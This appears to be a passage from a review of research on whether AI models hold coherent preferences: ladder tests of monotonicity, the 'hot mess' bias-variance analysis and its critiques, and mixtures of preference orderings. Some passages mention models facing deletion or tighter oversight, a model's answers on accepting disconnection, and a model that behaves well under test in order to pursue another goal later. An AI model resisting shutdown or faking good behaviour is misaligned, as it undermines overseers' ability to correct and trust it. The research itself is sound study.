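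Held-out pairs only recombine outcomes that the ranking has already scored, so Ajayi and colleagues wanted to test new outcomes whose place in the ranking should follow from the old choices. Suppose a model prefers A to B, and A+ is A with more of whatever makes it attractive. The model should then also prefer A+ to B. If it prefers B to A+, while still preferring A+ to A and A to B, its preferences form a cycle.

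This test also measures transitivity, but it is more demanding because two of the three options in each triad are nearly the same. In a triad drawn at random from 500 outcomes, the options usually differ a lot, so a model can rank, for example, a kayak, a carbon tax and an asteroid strike without making fine distinctions.

### How the ladder test works

The researchers began with 510 outcomes and kept the 146 that had a quality they could raise or lower. They excluded receiving \$100 because only the amount could vary, and abolishing the Electoral College because it either happens or doesn't. They also excluded a 20 percent rise in the number of Hindus because there is no agreement on which direction is better.

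Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 then wrote three worse and three better versions of each, making a seven-step ladder with the original in the middle. For the original "A human is happy for ten minutes", the lowest step describes a faint flicker of contentment, and the highest describes happiness more intense than any the person has felt before, which brings laughter, tears or a smile they can't suppress.

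Human reviewers picked out 35 ladders for revision, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then audited the full set with three checks. A ladder passed the first if GPT-5.5 chose the better step in at least 95 percent of direct comparisons within it, and the second if GPT-5.5 sorted all seven steps into exactly the intended order. For the third, GPT-5.5 judged whether each step changed only the intended quality. One hundred ladders passed all three checks. The third was lenient because the researchers counted inconclusive results as passes. Only nine of the 146 ladders passed it outright, and another 115 were inconclusive.

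For the main experiment, they compared every step with 30 fixed statements from other topics. A model answered each comparison 20 times, ten in each order. For each ladder and fixed statement, this produces a curve of seven win rates, $p_1$ to $p_7$, where a win means that the model chose the ladder's statement. The curve passes if the win rate never falls from one step to the next:

$$p_1 \leq p_2 \leq \dots \leq p_7$$

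Strict monotonicity is the share of curves that pass. With 100 ladders and 30 fixed statements, each model has 3,000 curves. The three invented curves below show wins out of 20 at each step.

| Curve | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady rise | 2 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 15 | 18 | Passes |
| One dip | 2 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 9 | 15 | 18 | Fails |
| Flat | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | Passes |

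In the second curve, the model chooses step 5 nine times and the inferior step 4 ten times, and the whole curve fails because of this one reversal. Ajayi and colleagues also give a real failure, from a Chinese open-weight model called GLM-4.5 Hybrid. The model chose between steps on the happiness ladder and saving one alligator from death. The ladder's win rate fell from step 3 to step 4 and again from step 6 to step 7, so at those two points the model became more inclined to save the alligator when the alternative was to make the person happier.

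### Consistent within a ladder, inconsistent outside it

When both options came from the same ladder, models chose the one intended to be better 97.3 percent of the time on average. When the options were compared with the fixed statements instead, only 59.5 percent of curves passed on average, with a range from 10.1 to 80.1 percent. In Zhou and Ackerman's experiments, fitted rankings predicted 94.3 percent of GPT-5.4 Mini's held-out choices on average, but without reasoning the model passed only 54.1 percent of the ladder curves.

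The table lists strict monotonicity for all 16 configurations, with reasoning off and on. It also lists the share of curves with a statistically significant upward trend under the Jonckheere–Terpstra test, which checks whether models choose the ladder's statement more often as the steps improve, even if the curve dips along the way.

| Model | Strict monotonicity, off | On | Upward trend, off | On |
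|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.0% | – | 81.5% | – |
| Mistral Small | – | 59.8% | – | 84.0% |
| Ministral 3B | 58.2% | – | 83.6% | – |
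| GLM-4.5 base | 10.1% | – | 87.4% | – |

Scores also varied by topic. With reasoning off, models averaged 68 percent on ladders about life and species, 40 percent on religion and 38 percent on personal freedom. With reasoning on, the averages were 89, 43 and 39 percent. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models are least coherent on subjects where people disagree, because the training text contains the same disagreement. They add that general imprecision can't explain the differences between topics, because it would affect all topics equally.

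The data can't support that conclusion. After the audit, religion had only one ladder, so bad wording in that ladder could account for the religion score. Personal freedom had three ladders, life and species had four, and United States politics had 29.

### Size, reasoning and training

The main evidence on size comes from the GPT-5.4 family, where the middle model, Mini, did best. It beat the larger standard model by about 13 points without reasoning and 16 points with it. But three models ranked at random would fall in size order only one time in six, so their failure to do so is weak evidence against a trend. Repeating the comparison with reasoning on adds little, because it uses the same three models.

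Comparisons between families fit less well with the view that coherence rises with capability. Two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3B, scored 60.0 and 58.2 percent without reasoning, while GPT-5.4 scored 58.6 percent with reasoning. In Wang and colleagues' sample, Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest capability score and GPT-5.4 tied for the highest. However, Opus 4.6, which is far more capable than either small model, is at the top of the table. Ajayi and colleagues do not correlate strict monotonicity with a capability index, and six of their 16 configurations are versions of GPT-5.4, so their results show clear exceptions to the trend but do not rule it out.

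They conjecture that distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, may explain why Mini beats the standard model. A distilled model might learn the larger model's most regular behavior and lose some of the irregular behavior. They offer no direct evidence for this, and Nano's score counts against it. If OpenAI made its small models by distillation, Nano should benefit too, but Nano without reasoning scores lower than every model except the base model.

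Switching reasoning on had a larger effect than size within this family. It added 32.9 points for Nano, 20.2 for Mini and 17.3 for the standard model, and Nano with reasoning scored well above the standard model without it. The effect was far smaller elsewhere, with gains of 4.1 points for Opus 4.6 and 2.1 for Nemotron 3 Super and a loss of 8.8 for GLM-4.5 Hybrid. So reasoning helped in five of six comparisons, but all the large gains come from one family. (These comparisons concern whether a model reasons at all, not how long it reasons.)

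The researchers also capped the GPT-5.4 models' output at 150 to 200 tokens when reasoning was on, compared with 3,000 for the other reasoning models. They discarded replies that contained no readable answer, but do not report how many. If the cap cut off many replies, the remaining ones may come disproportionately from questions that were easy for the model.

Ajayi and colleagues think that reasoning brings out order already present in a model rather than creating it. They point to GPT-5.4, where reasoning raised the score on life and species from 56 to 90 percent but the score on religion only from 7 to 10 percent. However, the weakest of the GPT-5.4 models gained the most, which fits their explanation less well. The religion figures also come from the only ladder on that topic.

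The base version of GLM-4.5, which was trained to continue text but not to act as an assistant, scored lowest. Of its curves, 10.1 percent passed, compared with 79.5 percent for GLM-4.5 Hybrid without reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues call this strong support for the idea that a base model is a mixture of many possible characters and that later training selects among them. If so, coherence would come largely from assistant training, a possibility that Wang and colleagues could not test.

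Part of the 69-point gap probably comes from the measurement. For the other models, the researchers collected written replies at temperature 0, a setting that makes a model pick its most likely next token almost every time. These replies produce many ties between neighboring steps, and the test counts a tie as a pass. For the base model, the researchers used the probabilities it assigned to the answers. If they didn't round these values, exact ties would be very rare and even a tiny reversal would make a curve fail.

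Many small dips in mostly rising curves would explain both the same model's low score and its other results. Its curves are very close to some smooth trend, and 87.4 percent of them rise significantly. The researchers attribute the low score to a strong trend in the wrong direction, but that is hard to reconcile with a test that detects only upward trends.

### What the pass rate hides

The flat curve in the earlier table passes because the model always chose the ladder's statement. These choices may be coherent, since someone who would save a child before an alligator has no reason to hesitate when the child's prospects improve a little. But a flat curve cannot contain contradictory choices. A model could score 100 percent by preferring every ladder statement to every fixed statement, or by ignoring the steps.

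Opus 4.6 has the highest strict monotonicity score, and Ajayi and colleagues describe its average curves as notably flat. With reasoning on, it also has the smallest share of curves that trend upward, at 58.0 percent. Across all 16 configurations, strict monotonicity correlates with the share of rising curves at about −0.54, so high scorers tend to be models whose choices depend less visibly on the step. Reasoning lowered the share of rising curves in all six models tested with and without it. Some of its benefit may therefore come from making models more decisive about which statement they prefer at every step, which leaves fewer curves where a reversal could occur.

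Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) scored flat responses in the opposite way. In *Beyond Mimicry*, they gave eight models a game in which one move also had a consequence for the model. In five versions, the highest-scoring move brought something unwelcome, such as deletion or tighter oversight. In the sixth, a lower-scoring move brought free time. They varied the intensity of each consequence from 0 to 10 and asked each question 50 times. If a model's choices barely changed with intensity, they recorded no trade-off and took this as a lack of evidence for a preference. Of the 48 combinations of model and consequence, 26 showed no trade-off and only five met their standard for coherence.

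Newer models were not consistently better in that study either. GPT-4o responded to intensity in all six categories, but its successor GPT-5 responded in only three. Gemini 1.5 Pro responded in none, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all six. In the categories where GPT-5 barely responded, it may have been maximizing only points, as instructed. A rule like strict monotonicity would treat a perfectly flat response as coherent, whereas Mikaelson and colleagues treat it as the absence of a preference. Whether a newer model appears to have improved can therefore depend on which rule is used.

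Strict monotonicity is too harsh a test in other cases. The curve with one dip climbs from 2 wins to 18, and the dip is a single reply. To measure how close a curve is to a steady trend, Ajayi and colleagues used isotonic regression, which finds the nearest curve that moves in only one direction. The fit explains 99.7 percent of the variation in the one-dip curve and an average of 93.2 percent across the 16 configurations.

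A curve can fail without containing a preference cycle. If a model chooses step 4 in 19 of 20 replies and step 5 in 18, the curve fails, even though the model clearly prefers both steps to the fixed statement. There is a cycle only if the majority switches sides, so that the model prefers step 4 to the fixed statement and the fixed statement to step 5. The researchers defined a count of curves that switch sides repeatedly and a resampling check that estimates whether chance could have produced a dip, but they reported results for neither.

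If a model's true win rates followed the steady rise in the table and its 20 replies at each step were independent, roughly 60 percent of the measured curves would still contain at least one dip by chance. The real figure is probably much lower, because at temperature 0 a model gives nearly the same reply each time it sees the same prompt. This removes most of the random variation, but it also means that 20 replies carry little more information than two, one for each order. The trend test counts all 20 as separate evidence, so its results probably reach significance too easily.

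Wording is a more likely source of error. Each step has a single wording, and the steps differ in more than the quality the researchers meant to vary. The middle step of the happiness ladder is seven words long, while the top step has about 40. GLM-4.5 Hybrid reversed twice, once when the wording changed from a detailed description to the plain original and once when it changed to the longest description. This could be a coincidence, but a model sensitive to phrasing would produce such dips even if its view of happiness were stable.

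Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, reduced these problems by averaging over five paraphrases and correcting for noise. They put nine frontier models in three simulated jobs, each with a moral dilemma. One model, for example, had to decide whether to recommend a more expensive plan to a confused elderly customer. They raised the stakes in five stages and collected 500 replies at each.

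Their measure divides the net change in a model's choices, from the lowest stakes to the highest, by the total movement along the way. A curve that never reverses scores 1. The one-dip curve has a net change of 0.80 and a total movement of 0.90, so it would score 0.89 before any correction for noise, whereas a test of strict monotonicity gives it no credit. Only five of the 27 combinations of model and job scored below 0.9. GPT-5.4 was among the models that reversed. It recommended the expensive plan less often up to the fourth price level, then more often at the fifth.

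These results are more favorable, but flat responses count as consistent here too, and averaging can hide contradictions. In one case, paraphrasing alone changed how often a model took the action by 99 percentage points. Libert and colleagues conclude that no model in their study had a coherent policy across all three jobs, mainly for reasons other than reversals.

### How much of the challenge holds up

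The ladder data contain a good deal of order. Ajayi and colleagues tried to predict held-out replies from the step number and the identity of the fixed statement. They scored the predictions by AUC, the chance that a reply choosing the ladder's statement gets a higher predicted probability than a reply rejecting it. Guessing would score 0.5. The average was 0.918, compared with 0.664 after the researchers shuffled the step numbers, so the steps clearly influence the models' choices. For Opus 4.6 with reasoning, however, the shuffled data still gave 0.757, which means that the fixed statement alone predicts many of its replies, as it would if the curves were flat.

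These data even show a rise with size on one measure, though the researchers give it less weight. When models compared steps of the same ladder directly, GPT-5.4 Nano, Mini and the standard model made no mistakes on 24, 56 and 70 of the 100 ladders without reasoning, and on 64, 79 and 85 with it. Ministral 3B made no mistakes on 12, and Llama 3.1 8B on 34. GPT-5.5 selected the ladders, which may favor the closely related GPT-5.4 models but does not obviously explain the order among them.

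These comparisons require a model to recognize which of two similar descriptions is better, and larger models seem to do this more reliably. In the comparisons with fixed statements, the model also has to weigh happiness against an alligator's life and keep to the same exchange rate when the description changes. GPT-5.4 was almost perfect at the first task, yet more than 40 percent of its curves on the second contained a reversal even with reasoning on. Some of those reversals are trivial, and the published scores don't show how many. The results still count against treating a well-fitting utility function as proof that a model will extend its values consistently to new cases. They challenge the trend that Mazeika and colleagues reported much less, because that trend concerned how well one ranking fits a fixed list of outcomes.

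## The view that harder tasks make capable models less consistent

A model can state a preference between a kayak and a horse with a one-letter answer. Some researchers instead look for inconsistency in longer, harder tasks, and expect it to persist or even grow as models improve. Their evidence comes from tasks with right answers, so it concerns errors, not preferences. There is fairly convincing evidence that a model's errors vary more between attempts when it reasons for longer. The evidence that larger models make less consistent errors is much weaker, and depends on measuring inconsistency as a share of all error.

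### The hot mess hypothesis

In a blog post, Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposed that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently, an idea he called the hot mess theory. He was responding to the forecast that an advanced system will single-mindedly pursue one goal. He pointed out that people seem to be the smartest creatures on Earth, yet their goals conflict and change, and they often sabotage themselves. He also argued that pursuing only one well-defined goal is a very strong constraint, which gets harder to meet as a system becomes more complex.

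He tested the idea by surveying 14 scientists he knew, all with a background in neuroscience or machine learning. Four of them listed 60 entities: machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and institutions. Five (including one of the four) ranked the entities by intelligence. Six others ranked them by coherence, defined partly as how well one could explain an entity's behavior as trying to optimize a single fixed utility function. Among living creatures, organizations and machine learning models alike, entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

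Sohl-Dickstein called this a pilot experiment. The six coherence raters disagreed widely, and he acknowledged that people may judge clever behavior incoherent because they can't follow it. On the forum LessWrong, where the post was titled *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, commenters suspected that the raters had confused coherence with simplicity. One wrote that an oak tree seems coherent because a simple description covers most of what it does, even though it will not pull a lever for water when it is dry. The same commenter pointed out that an organization can become well known by being either intelligent or coherent. Among well-known organizations, the two qualities could therefore be negatively correlated even if they are unrelated in general. The survey is thus weak evidence of how people see these entities, and even weaker evidence of how the entities behave.

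A footnote in the post had more influence on later research. It restated the hypothesis in statistical terms: when a very intelligent system fails to do what people want, its failures will be mostly erratic rather than directed at some other goal.

### Splitting error into bias and variance

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), which Sohl-Dickstein coauthored, reports an experiment based on the footnote. The researchers gave a model the same task at least 30 times and split its error into bias and variance. Bias is the error that remains after averaging all the attempts, so it captures consistent mistakes. Variance is the scatter of the attempts around that average.

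$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from inconsistency between attempts and not from a consistent mistake. Over a set of tasks, it is

$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\sum_i \text{variance}_i}{\sum_i \text{error}_i}$$

An error-incoherence score of 0 means that a model goes wrong in the same way every time, and a score of 1 means that all of its error is variance. Suppose a model has a squared bias of 0.04 and a variance of 0.06. Its total error is 0.10, so its error-incoherence is 0.06/0.10, or 0.60. A better model has a squared bias of 0.01 and a variance of 0.03, which gives a total error of 0.04 and an error-incoherence of 0.75. The better model has less of both kinds of error, but its error-incoherence is higher because its squared bias is 75% lower while its variance is only 50% lower.

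Hägele and colleagues measured variance as a share of total error because they wanted to know what kind of failure remains as models improve. They argue that failures will resemble the pursuit of a wrong goal if bias dominates, and industrial accidents if variance does.

### Longer reasoning, less consistent errors

The main experiments covered Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family at sizes up to 32 billion parameters. The work dates from summer 2025, and much stronger models have since appeared. The tasks included the multiple-choice tests GPQA and MMLU, and SWE-bench, in which a model fixes real software problems and unit tests check whether its code works. The researchers also used safety questions from the human-written part of Model-Written Evals, such as whether a model would accept being disconnected.

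The researchers sorted the questions by how long a model reasoned about them, or by how many actions it took on SWE-bench. Error-incoherence rose with length for all the main models on all of these tasks. Some safety questions had no answer options, so the researchers could not measure bias against a correct choice. Instead, they converted the answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and found that the answers generally spread further apart as reasoning got longer. In one extreme case, which they picked for its high variance, Sonnet 4 switched between two opposite answers about disconnection on almost every attempt.

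Models reason for longer on harder questions, so this pattern could reflect difficulty alone. To separate reasoning length from difficulty, Hägele and colleagues compared longer and shorter attempts at the same GPQA question, split at the median reasoning length. The longer attempts had much higher error-incoherence, although their accuracy was similar. SWE-bench attempts with more actions showed the same pattern.

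This comparison holds the question fixed, but it doesn't show that long reasoning causes inconsistency. A model that gets confused on one attempt may both write more and arrive at an unusual answer.

### Larger models on easy and hard questions

To study the effect of model size, the researchers tested Qwen3 models on MMLU and grouped the questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them. On easy questions, error-incoherence fell as models got larger. On the hardest group it stayed level or rose, a trend they describe as noisy. Bias fell with size at a similar rate in every group, but variance fell more slowly on the hard questions and so made up more of the remaining error.

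They found a similar pattern on GPQA and in Google's Gemma 3 family, but Meta's Llama 3 family showed no rise on MMLU, even for the hardest questions. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a critical post on LessWrong, points out that Gemma 3's error-incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups and rose only slightly in the fifth. The post regards the increases for Qwen3 as noise. Reasoning length also predicted error-incoherence better than model size did, so the effect of size is small by comparison.

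Variance's share of the error rose more clearly with model size in an artificial task. Hägele and colleagues trained small networks, with between about 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, bias fell much faster than variance. The researchers infer that models learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps. However, they ran these networks from 4,096 different starting points without random sampling, so the variance seems to come from differences between starting points. In the language model experiments, it came from repeated attempts at one task.

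In a blog post they revised after criticism, Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence in their study as inconsistent and call the result on long tasks their most robust. That is a fair reading of the data and a more modest claim than the 2023 hypothesis.

A better model might also be less consistent on hard tasks simply because it no longer always fails them. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied agents, which are models that carry out tasks using tools. They score the consistency of an agent's results on a task as $(2p - 1)^2$, where $p$ is its success rate. An agent that always fails or always succeeds scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. As an agent's success rate on a task rises from 0 to 1, its consistency therefore falls and then recovers. Improvement could make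 an agent more consistent on easy tasks, which it already gets mostly right, but less consistent on hard tasks that it used to fail almost every time.

Across 15 models and two benchmarks, Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, while accuracy improved more. Their overall reliability score combines consistency, robustness, and how well an agent's confidence predicts its success. The result supports the view that ability can improve faster than consistency, but it does not show that agents became less reliable.

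### How reasoning can both reduce and accompany inconsistency

Developers let users set a reasoning budget, which controls how much a model may reason before it answers. Larger budgets improved accuracy on GPQA and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. The finding that longer reasoning goes with less consistent errors comes from a different comparison, which sorts attempts made under the same conditions by how long the model reasoned, whereas raising the budget changes the conditions for every attempt.

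Reasoning can make a model more consistent overall even if its longest attempts are its least consistent. Suppose a model departs from its usual answer in 30 of 100 attempts without reasoning, and in 20 of 100 with it. Of those 20 departures, 5 occur in the 50 shortest attempts and 15 in the 50 longest.

Ajayi and colleagues found gains on the ladder test when they switched reasoning on. These gains are compatible with Hägele and colleagues' results for the same reason, since switching reasoning on also changed the conditions for every attempt. The ladder test had no right answers either, so it measured whether choices were consistent with each other rather than how errors divide into bias and variance.

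The reason a larger budget helps is uncertain. Hägele and colleagues suggest that it gives models more chances to notice and correct mistakes. As a rough check, they counted how often the word "Wait" appeared in Qwen3's reasoning, since it often marks a change of direction. The word's frequency had no clear relation to error-incoherence on GPQA, and on MMLU error-incoherence was higher when the word appeared more often.

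Averaging separate attempts reduces variance more predictably. When the researchers averaged up to 32 of o4-mini's answers on GPQA, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers while bias stayed the same. An agent that has already deleted a file or sent a payment can't average its attempts this way.

### What a share of error conceals

The LessWrong post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that error-incoherence can be high even when error is negligible. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would score almost 1, while a broken program that always gives the same wrong answer would score 0. In a reply, one of the study's authors accepted the point about the broken program but maintained that a model with almost no bias would be a much better prospect, because any unintended goals it pursued would differ between attempts. In another reply, the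 research team conceded that "coherence" had been a confusing word for what they would more precisely call "cross-sample error-consistency". The revised paper uses the term error-incoherence.

*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed criticism. For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues mainly used a version of the formula that averages the logarithms of probabilities. When each attempt is a single letter, this average puts almost all of the probability on the model's most common answer. If that answer is right, the bias is close to zero and nearly all of the error counts as variance, however rare the errors are. Graham and colleagues demonstrated this by running the original study's code on invented sets of nine answers to one question.

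| How the nine answers divide | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|
| Eight right, one wrong | 1.000 |
| Four right, three on one wrong option, two on the other | 0.997 |
| Three on each of the three options | 0.940 |
| One right, eight on the same wrong option | 0.125 |

A model that is right eight times out of nine scores higher than one that spreads its answers evenly over all three options. The score makes sense as a description of errors, since the first model's only error departs from its usual answer, so a majority vote would remove it. But the score is a poor guide to how consistently the model behaves.

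Over a whole test, the score is roughly the number of answers that differ from the model's usual answer, divided by the number of wrong answers. For example, suppose a test has 100 questions and each model attempts every question ten times. A weak model answers 50 questions correctly nine times out of ten, and gives the same wrong answer every time to the other 50. It departs from its usual answer 50 times and is wrong 550 times, so it scores about 0.09. A stronger model always gets 60 questions right, gets 30 right nine times out of ten, and always gives the same wrong answer to the last 10. It departs from its usual answer 30 times and is wrong 130 times, so it scores about 0.23, which is higher even though it departs from its usual answer less often.

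The version for SWE-bench, which uses ordinary squared error, has a similar property. If a model's code passes a unit test with probability $p$, its error is $1 - p$ and its variance is $p(1 - p)$. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the error, which equals $p$. A model that passes the test 60 percent of the time therefore scores 0.60, and one that passes 90 percent of the time scores 0.90.

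Graham and colleagues then reanalyzed the study's data with four other measures, including how often two attempts at the same question disagree and how often an answer differs from the model's most common one. On all four, the largest model was less inconsistent than the smallest in all three families, even on the hardest fifth of MMLU. The same was true on GPQA. Larger models therefore give conflicting answers to hard questions less often, even in families where error-incoherence rises, which leaves little support for the claim that they are less consistent in the everyday sense.

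The finding about reasoning length holds up better. Error-incoherence rises on the questions that models reason about longest, even though accuracy falls on them, which should tend to lower the score if it mainly tracks accuracy. When the researchers compared long and short attempts at the same question, accuracy barely differed, so it can't explain much of the gap in error-incoherence between those attempts.

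### Failing at a task and lacking a goal

Hägele and colleagues treat bias as a sign of a wrong goal and variance as a sign of no stable goal. The LessWrong post replies that a model can be biased because it lacks ability. The smallest networks in the artificial task stop short of the lowest point because they can't follow the path, which doesn't suggest that they prefer a different point. Similarly, a student who always forgets to carry the one makes a consistent mistake without trying to get sums wrong.

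Variance does not show that a model lacks a goal, either. A chess player may lose ten games in ten different ways while trying to win all of them. One commenter on the post adds that in some games the best strategy is to randomize, so a perfect player of rock-paper-scissors would vary its moves on purpose.

One defender of the study's relevance argues that a highly capable system with the wrong goal should fail consistently, because it could work out how to achieve that goal and would rarely have reason to act at random. Mostly erratic failures would then be evidence that a system is not like this. But the same commenter thinks a well-calibrated account would call the study "extremely weak evidence" about much more capable AI. Hägele and colleagues also believe their tasks involved no meaningful mismatch between what developers intended and what they trained the models to do, so there was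 little reason for wrong goals to appear. A model that behaved well during tests in order to pursue another goal later would also show few consistent errors.

Erratic failures may have little to do with a model's goals. *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, another LessWrong post, distinguishes losing track of information from earlier in a task, failing to look for missing information, and having the wrong values. It predicts that lost information explains most of the rise with length. It proposes testing this by repeating the information just before the decision to see whether the error disappears, but doesn't report running the test. The explanation is plausible for SWE-bench, where instructions may be many steps back, but less plausible for a short GPQA question.

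The measure also can't assess goals directly, because bias has to be measured against a correct answer. In *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, Kinne (2026) argues that a model could give consistent answers and pass such tests while those answers gradually become less accurate. Kinne founded a company that offers a method for detecting this problem, but the limitation is real. It matters even more for preferences, since there is no correct answer to whether a model should prefer a kayak to a horse.

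### Why preference cycles can fall at the same time

A model can have both fewer preference cycles and higher error-incoherence because a cycle rate counts contradictions among all its choices, while error-incoherence measures only the share of its error that comes from variance. In the worked example, variance fell from 0.06 to 0.03 while its share of the error rose from 0.60 to 0.75. If lower variance also means fewer accidental cycles, a model that improved this way would have a lower cycle rate and higher error-incoherence. The measures that Graham and colleagues applied to the same data are closer to a cycle rate, and they also fall as model size increases.

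The methods also treat scatter differently. Mazeika and colleagues fitted their rankings to 20 pooled replies per pair, which removes much of the variation that Hägele and colleagues set out to measure. Pooling can't fully explain the different results, because Wang and colleagues counted cycles without pooling both orders and still found fewer in more capable models.

Difficulty probably matters too. Most preference questions are short, and on easy questions error-incoherence also fell as models grew. Graham and colleagues asked 16 models from OpenAI and Anthropic 175 short questions with high stakes or clear answers, 20 times each. Depending on the model, all 20 answers were compatible on 71 to 94 percent of the questions. Graham and colleagues designed the test to catch only obvious contradictions, so these figures do not show that the models are coherent.

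The two views would conflict if the same models contradicted their own preferences more often as they became more capable, at least on difficult choices. Neither the preference studies nor Hägele and colleagues tested this. A test would require choices that a model can make only after long work, such as which of three research plans to pursue after investigating each. The choices would have to be repeated often enough to distinguish cyclic preferences from random variation.

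## The view that one model holds several preference orderings

Researchers who pool a model's answers usually assume that the answers come from one ranking and treat leftover contradictions as noise. Chawla and colleagues propose instead that a model has several internally consistent rankings, and that different replies come from different rankings. If they are right, neither a preference cycle in the pooled answers is evidence of muddled preferences, nor is a high coherence score evidence of a single set of values. Their data probably contain more structure than one score per option can explain, but it is much less certain that this structure consists of separate value systems.

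Chawla and colleagues expect a model to hold several rankings because it learns from text by millions of authors whose values conflict, and developers then train it on judgments from many people who may apply different standards. They call the result a "parliament of thoughts". This would matter in practice because a user normally sees one reply. If a model answered from one ranking 70 percent of the time and from its opposite 30 percent of the time, it would look settled in a pooled score, but nearly a third of its users would get the contrary advice.

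### How consistent orderings produce a cycle

The idea comes from the theory of voting. Ramon Llull noticed in the thirteenth century that voters with consistent individual preferences can produce an inconsistent group result, and the Marquis de Condorcet later formalized the problem. Suppose a model has three orderings of the options A, B and C, and uses one at random, with equal probability, each time it answers.

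| Ordering, best first | A or B? | B or C? | A or C? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A | B | A |
| B, C, A | B | B | C |
| C, A, B | A | C | C |
| Pooled result | A, two to one | B, two to one | C, two to one |

None of the individual orderings contains a cycle, but the pooled answers put A over B, B over C, and C over A. Cycles caused by random error tend to disappear as replies accumulate, but this one would remain, because more replies only bring each result closer to a two-to-one majority.

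A model can also have several orderings that don't show up as inconsistency in its pooled answers. Suppose it uses the ordering A, B, C in 80 percent of its replies and the exact reverse in the other 20 percent. Every pair then splits 80 to 20 in favor of the first ordering, so the pooled answers contain no cycles and a single fitted ranking predicts every majority. The 92 percent held-out accuracy that Mazeika and colleagues found for GPT-4o therefore shows that the majority preferences mostly fit one ranking, but it doesn't rule out a minority ordering.

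### Testing for a single score

Chawla and colleagues had seven open-weight models compare pairs of items within four sets of 50. For two sets, the questions had right answers. The models chose which of two US cities has more people and which of two isotopes has the longer half-life. For the other two, they chose which of two jokes is funnier and which of two people a runaway car should hit, with characters from the Moral Machine, an online experiment on such dilemmas. The researchers asked about all 1,225 pairs in each set in four wordings and both orders, several times each, and labeled the items with random letters.

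They then tested a property called strong stochastic transitivity. Write $p_{AB}$ for the probability that the model chooses A over B. If A beats B at least half the time, and B beats C at least half the time, then

$$p_{AC} \geq \max(p_{AB},\, p_{BC})$$

For example, if A beats B in 70 percent of replies and B beats C in 80 percent, A should beat C in at least 80 percent. If A beats C in only 65 percent, the shortfall is 0.15. In the voting example, A should beat C at least two thirds of the time but does so only one third of the time.

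Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons*, explain why a model with one score per item must satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. In the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of choosing the higher-scored item depends only on the gap between the two scores, and never falls as the gap widens. If A scores above B and B above C, the gap from A to C is the sum of the other two gaps, so A must beat C at least as reliably as A beats B or B beats C. The same argument works for any rule that turns gaps into probabilities, provided the random error has the same distribution for every item. Strong stochastic transitivity is also a reasonable standard, since Shah and colleagues cite experiments on human choice in which it usually held even though the specific formulas failed.

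Real data will show some shortfall by chance. To estimate how much, Chawla and colleagues calculated each item's average win rate, found the curve that best predicts choice probabilities from the gaps between win rates, and simulated 1,000 data sets from it. The models' actual shortfalls were larger than the simulated ones in nearly every combination of model and item set. The excess also appeared within each wording and order, so a mixture of wordings or a tendency to pick the first option can't explain it.

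On the moral dilemmas, the typical excess, averaged over all triads of items, ranged from 0.026 for GPT-OSS 20B to 0.092 for OLMo 3 7B, or roughly 3 to 9 percentage points. An excess of this size matters, but it leaves most of the ordering intact.

The test has two weaknesses. First, the proof holds only if every item has equal error, but the Thurstonian model of Mazeika and colleagues gives each outcome its own variance. If A, B and C have means of 1.0, 0.5 and 0, and variances of 3.92, 0.08 and 0.08, the Thurstonian formula gives A beating B 60 percent of the time, B beating C 89 percent and A beating C only 69 percent. Strong stochastic transitivity fails, although the order is A, B, C throughout. A chooser could produce this pattern if its reactions to one option vary more than its reactions to the others.

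Only a cycle in the majority choices would rule out the Thurstonian model. Chawla and colleagues show one in GPT-OSS 20B, which tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. However, their summary table reports shortfalls, not the number of majority cycles, so it doesn't show how common these cycles are.

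The second weakness is that the published procedure draws two random letters as labels for each pair and keeps them for every wording and both orders. If a model likes some letters more than others, each pair gets its own small bias, which repeating the question will not average out, so a model with one ranking could fail the test. Chawla and colleagues mention that researchers could repeat the test within fixed labels, but they concentrated on wording and order. Drawing new letters for every question would be an easy way to settle this.

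### Counting the orderings

To find out how many orderings would explain the choices, the researchers fitted a mixture model, which treats each reply as a draw from one of several rankings. Ordering $k$ has a weight $\pi_k$, its own scores $\theta_k$, and a share of replies $\alpha_k$ in which the model just tosses a coin. The probability of choosing $i$ over $j$ is

$$p_{ij} = \sum_k \pi_k \left[ \frac{\alpha_k}{2} + (1-\alpha_k)\, \frac{e^{\theta_{ik}}}{e^{\theta_{ik}} + e^{\theta_{jk}}} \right]$$

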